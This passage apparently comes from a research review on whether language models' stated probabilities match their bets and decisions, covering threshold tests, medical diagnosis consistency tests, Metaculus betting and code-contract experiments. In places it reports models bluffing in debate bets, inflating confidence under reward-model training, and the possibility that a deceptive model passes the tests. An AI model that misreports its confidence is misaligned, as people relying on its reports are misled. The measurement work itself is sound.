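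Moon points out that stating a threshold t might change a model's beliefs, which could explain why some models answered a question at a high t after declining it at a lower one. The experiment can't rule this out. To test whether the models apply the threshold to a probability, Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring t, the models averaged 0.04. When the prompt posed the same choice without a question or an answer, the average rose to 0.18.

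Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better when given the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers in the abstention format, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Thresholds measured with stated odds apply to bets on facts only if the model treats stated probabilities and its own estimates alike, and these two models apparently did not.

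The contrast with GPT-5.6 Terra may be due to capability, but the tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder prompt the model to reason before it makes a decision about a patient, a player or an experiment. In Moon's main experiment, the model gives a short answer to a trivia question and bets on that answer. Testing Terra on Moon's questions, with and without reasoning first, would show which of these differences matters.

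## Whether the bet measures a credence or repeats the reported probability

A language model generates each piece of its answer from all the text before it, including what it has just written. If a model reports that E is 60% likely and is then asked what it would pay for the $100 ticket, the 60% is already in the text, just as stated odds would be, so the model can give the risk-neutral price of $60 by repeating that figure.

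Reasoning before a bet can cause the same problem even if nobody asks for a report, because the model may write "about 60%" before it names a price. Asking for the price first doesn't help much, since the model may then choose a report that justifies the price. An experimenter can test how far the price depends on the written number by editing that number, for example from 60% to 40%. If the price falls to $40, the model is using the number. If the price stays near $60, the model is basing it on something else.

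If the report and the bet take place in separate conversations, the model can't see its reported probability when it bets, though it may work out 60% again and multiply the payoff by that. Agreement between separate conversations is still better evidence of a credence than agreement within one. A number that the model reaches repeatedly, and that also fits its decisions when nobody mentions probability, plays much of the role of a credence.

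A model's bet may not match the probability it wrote down, either. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compares debating models' private reasoning with the confidence they expressed. Only 40% to 50% of the private reasoning contained a numerical estimate. Where there was an estimate, its mismatch with expressed confidence was highest, at 20.4%, when the models bet publicly. Some models wrote that they were betting strategically, so a bet the opponent can see may be partly a bluff.

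### Two tests that need no utility function

Yamin, Tang and colleagues kept reports and decisions in separate conversations and used two tests to check whether the two were consistent. To pass the first test, the decision must carry no information about the truth beyond what the report contains.

For example, suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it, so the reports are right on average. But in the separate conversations, the model diagnoses disease in 40 of the patients, half of whom are ill, and declares the other 60 healthy, a sixth of whom are ill. The diagnoses distinguish between patients with the same reported risk, so 30% can't be the credence behind every diagnosis.

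Utility curvature affects what an agent does at a credence of 30%, but it can't make the agent treat ill patients differently from healthy ones if its credence is the same for both. If the agent chooses partly at random, its random choices would be unrelated to who is ill. Yamin, Tang and colleagues prove this for a broad class of roughly rational agents, and extend it to agents with the loss aversion and probability weighting of prospect theory. An observer can therefore run the test without telling the model to be risk-neutral.

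The proof assumes that the value of a decision depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. A model that put more weight on missed disease in older patients would break this assumption. It might diagnose them more readily than younger patients at the same credence. If older patients were also ill more often than its credences implied, its diagnoses would carry extra information about who is ill without reflecting a different belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues deliberately count such information as part of the belief, because an outside observer couldn't distinguish the two.

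Their second test is whether decisions change in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. This would be simple to check if the models could only answer yes or no, but they could also defer, and an observer doesn't know how a model values deferring. So the researchers sort the reports into five groups from lowest to highest and record how often the model makes each decision in each group. They look for a score between 0 and 1 for each decision such that the average score rises from group to group. Each score represents how much more valuable the decision is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy.

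If "healthy" scores 0, deferring scores 0.5 and "ill" scores 1, a group with 80% "healthy" verdicts and 20% deferrals averages 0.10. A group with 60% "healthy" verdicts, 30% deferrals and 10% "ill" verdicts averages 0.25. The test statistic is the smallest rise in average score between neighboring groups, with the scores chosen to make that smallest rise as large as possible. If the statistic is negative, no allowed utility function can make the decisions consistent with the reported probabilities.

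If a model passes both tests, some roughly rational agent that believed the reports could have produced the same data. Yamin, Tang and colleagues say that this is closer to failing to disprove a report than to proving it, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. A model that always exaggerates could also pass. If it reports 80% when its credence is 50%, and overstates its other credences without changing their order, the reports still contain the same information and the decisions still rise with them. Because the tests assume nothing about utility, they can't determine how large a credence is.

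### Diagnoses that revealed more than the reports

The researchers applied the tests to four medical tasks. Two used real data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used statistical models of fever and crying in children, built by a pediatrics expert. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 patients per task, with five repetitions.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the patient's condition that was missing from the reports. To measure how much, the researchers trained one statistical predictor on the report alone and another on the report and the decision. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error.

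| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

Yamin, Tang and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is true on average, but for heart disease the discrepancy was noticeable even for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The near-zero results for diabetes are also less reassuring than they look, because a model that makes the same decision about almost every patient reveals little through its decisions, even if its reports leave something out.

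Rescaling the reported risks to match how often patients were ill didn't remove the extra information. This is expected, since rescaling can't separate patients with the same reported risk.

Some of the extra information may come from random variation. Reports on the same patient had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across repetitions. If a model forms a slightly different credence in each conversation, its decision in the second conversation is like another noisy reading, and two predict the truth better than one. The model could then fail the test even if each report matched its credence at the time. Averaging many reports on each patient before adding the decision would show how much of the effect remains.

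The decisions also resemble reports more than bets. The model was asked whether it could make a decision, and then what it would decide if it had to. In the prompt, "Yes" meant the patient was likely to have the condition. A model can answer this by checking whether its probability is above 50%, without weighing the consequences of a mistake. The experiment therefore compares two ways of expressing a belief, and a decision with real stakes might have matched the reports less closely.

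In the second test, the decisions clearly moved with the reports in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the result was too close to zero to tell, and Llama's decisions about fever clearly failed the test. The diabetes results were again the weakest.

The reports should also be coherent as probabilities. For example, the chance of disease for a patient of unknown age should equal the average of the age groups' chances, weighted by how likely the patient is to be in each group. The models typically broke this rule by much more than statistical predictors trained on the real frequencies, and no model was consistently best. A model's reports can therefore fit its decisions fairly well without being coherent, which is a problem for the method that infers a credence from the prices of E and not-E.

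### Bets against the model's own forecast

Agreement was much worse when models bet on real future events. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would reach $100 billion in revenue in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first gave a probability for each event. The researchers measured this both as a written number and from the model's scores for the answers "true" and "false".

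In a separate prompt, the models bet up to $100 at odds set by the forecasters' probability. The prompt told them to act as "an expert trader" and maximize a linear utility function in one version and a logarithmic one in the other. The linear version in effect told the models to maximize expected profit on facts whose true odds they weren't given.

If the market puts an event at 45.4% and a model's credence is 70%, it should bet on Yes in both versions. With linear utility it should stake the whole $100, and with logarithmic utility it should stake

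(0.70 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454) = 45% of its money.

An observer can work backwards from the $45 stake to a credence of 70%, but not from the $100 one.

Pal and colleagues found that the models often bet on the wrong side given their stated beliefs. No model bet on the right side more than 79% of the time in any version, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. For most models in the logarithmic version, the average stake was further from the correct stake than a stake of zero would have been. Risk aversion can't explain bets on the wrong side, because a cautious bettor would make a smaller bet on the right side.

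In a simpler case, the models had to apply the utility functions to bets on a fair coin at odds that undervalued one side. GPT-4o and both Gemini models staked the correct amount every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small did so with linear utility and at least chose the right side with logarithmic utility. Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of its four bets. Pal and colleagues take this as evidence that the stronger models' problem is not an inability to work out the bet.

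But the coin test can't detect a likely mistake, betting on the more probable outcome instead of the underpriced one, because neither side of a fair coin is more probable. For example, a model that gives an event a 30% chance when the market gives it 20% should bet on Yes, because Yes is underpriced, but it may bet on No because it assigns No a higher probability.

The prompt may have contributed too. In Pal and colleagues' printed Metaculus example, the only sample calculation ends in a bet on Yes, while the coin prompt has a sample for each side. If models imitated the sample, they would bet on Yes too often regardless of their forecasts. The models also saw the market probability only when they bet, so they could have revised their forecasts at that point. Their reasons to revise depend on how they understood the market. According to the main text, the researchers told the models that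 the market was fair, but in the printed prompt they call it inefficient.

The disagreement suggests that these models weren't simply multiplying out their earlier reports. This doesn't make the bets a better measure of credence, because the models may have misunderstood the odds. The sides that each model chose in the linear and logarithmic versions had a correlation of about 85% to 90%. We would expect this agreement if changing the utility function didn't change the credence, but a habit of betting on Yes would also produce it.

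Misunderstanding was also a problem in earlier work. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a Mistral model for fair betting odds on their own answers. Someone who is 90% sure should give odds of 9 to 1. When the researchers used a short version of the question, GPT-4o gave even odds 81% of the time. For the other two models, the odds had no significant relationship with reported confidence. Smolin and Wilder found that a single report predicts most of what the best recent models decide. This suggests that newer models do better, but Smolin and Wilder also used different tasks and prompts.

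### Contracts to write code

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the study mentioned earlier that found risk aversion in every model, Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to write a short program. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, so a risk-neutral model should accept a contract when its credence in success is above 50%. The researchers arranged the contracts so that each model could do half of them.

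The models included members of the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all run without extended reasoning. The prompt gave them the goal of maximizing profit but also told them to decline any contract unless they were confident of success. Each reply gave a likelihood of success and then, on the same line, a decision.

Barkan and colleagues took the reported likelihood as the credence. For each level of profit w, they found the threshold p that best separated the accepted contracts from the declined ones. At that threshold the model should be indifferent, so

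p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

Rearranging this shows that each dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the one before. If p is 80%, each dollar is worth a quarter of the previous one. If p is 50%, every dollar is worth the same, so utility is linear.

The thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions, and the resulting utility functions always rose with profit. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions are approximately rational given their reports, which they take as some support for the reports. But the formula guarantees a rising utility function for any threshold between 0% and 100%. The accuracy of the thresholds is also weak evidence, because the model had just written the likelihood when it made its decision. A model could produce the same accuracy by making up a number and accepting whenever the number was high enough.

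For most models, risk aversion was roughly constant once profit was at least −$2, which corresponds to a fixed threshold. If that threshold were 80%, going from −$2 to −$1 would be worth about 262,000 times as much to the model as going from $7 to $8. Such a curve may fit the decisions, but it is an implausible account of how much the model values money.

### Overstated confidence with linear utility

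The same decisions also fit a model with linear utility that exaggerates its confidence. Suppose it reports four times the odds it believes, so that a credence of 50% becomes a report of 80% and a credence of 20% becomes a report of 50%. It accepts a contract when its credence is above 50%, which is exactly when its report is above 80%. Its reports and decisions would all match those of the risk-averse model. As Whitmeyer pointed out, a low credence can explain a refused bet as well as a curved utility function can.

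Barkan and colleagues found less risk aversion in most models when profit was below −$2. On the linear reading, if the threshold changes with profit, the exaggeration must change too, so these models exaggerated less after repeated failures. This is plausible because the prompt included an instruction to learn from failed contracts.

There is independent evidence that the reported probabilities were too high. Every model's average reported chance of success stayed above 50%, although each model could do only half of the contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, but its reported chance of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues see this as a sign of strong risk aversion. We would also expect it if the model's credence had become more realistic while its reports remained inflated.

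Training may inflate reports in this way. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. The reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. But this training could also make a model sincerely overestimate itself. Its credence would then be as inflated as its report, and Barkan and colleagues' reading could still be right.

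Varying the payoffs would help to separate the explanations. The table shows the lowest reported likelihood at which a model would accept the bet, assuming that failure always costs $1 and that the threshold is 80% when the reward is $1. The last column is for a model that takes "confident" to mean at least 80% and ignores the payoffs.

| Reward for success | Curved utility, accurate report | Linear utility, odds overstated fourfold | Accepts only when "confident" |
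|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| $4 | 75% | 50% | 80% |
| $9 | 75% | 31% | 80% |

With the curved utility function, even an unlimited reward would be worth only a third as much as the dollar at risk, so the threshold never falls below 75%. A risk-neutral model that exaggerates would accept contracts with a much lower chance of success as the reward grew. This test couldn't easily distinguish a model with the curved utility function from one that is following the instruction to be confident, but removing that instruction could. If the chance of success were stated, a model that exaggerates only its own reports should accept a $1 contract once that chance passes 50%, while one with the curved utility function should accept it only above 80%.

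### When an instruction changes the report

Asking a model to decide rationally may also change the probability it reports. The rational-investor sentence that Bini and colleagues used made models report very high confidence more often. If a model bases its bet on the probability it reported, both will shift together, and comparing them won't reveal the change.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested a related instruction, which told models that their score would depend on the squared error of their probabilities. This scoring rule rewards a risk-neutral model for reporting its true credence. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, reports with and without the instruction typically differed by 7 to 11 percentage points, no more than we would expect from random variation. For Llama 4 Scout, they differed by about 22 points, compared with about 14 expected from random variation. We can't tell from the reports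 alone whether Llama's original reports differed from its credence or the instruction changed its credence.

Other scoring rules can lead a model to report something other than its credence. If the score depends on the absolute error, a model with a credence of 60% minimizes its expected error by reporting 100%, which gives 0.40, compared with 0.48 for reporting 60%. A model told to maximize its expected score might therefore report its credence less accurately because it followed the instruction. The experimenter should ask for the probability without attaching a reward, or use a rule such as squared error that rewards reporting the true credence.

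None of the three main experiments here can show how an instruction to be risk-neutral changes an inferred credence. Pal and colleagues specified a utility function in every betting prompt, Barkan and colleagues always asked for maximum profit, and Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave no risk instruction. To measure the effect, researchers would have to offer the model bets on the same propositions with and without the instruction, and ask for its probabilities in separate conversations under both conditions. Adding risk-averse and risk-seeking instructions would turn this into the test described earlier, in which the decision threshold should change but the credence should not.

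Propositions with a known correct probability would make the results easier to interpret. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a utility function and uses tasks in which the evidence determines the right probability. If the right answer is 60% and a model reports 80% but bets as a risk-neutral agent with a credence of 60% would, the report is probably the faulty measurement. If the model reports 80% and bets accordingly, it may have misjudged the evidence, or its bet may repeat a mistaken report. Only separate conversations or an edited report could help distinguish these explanations.
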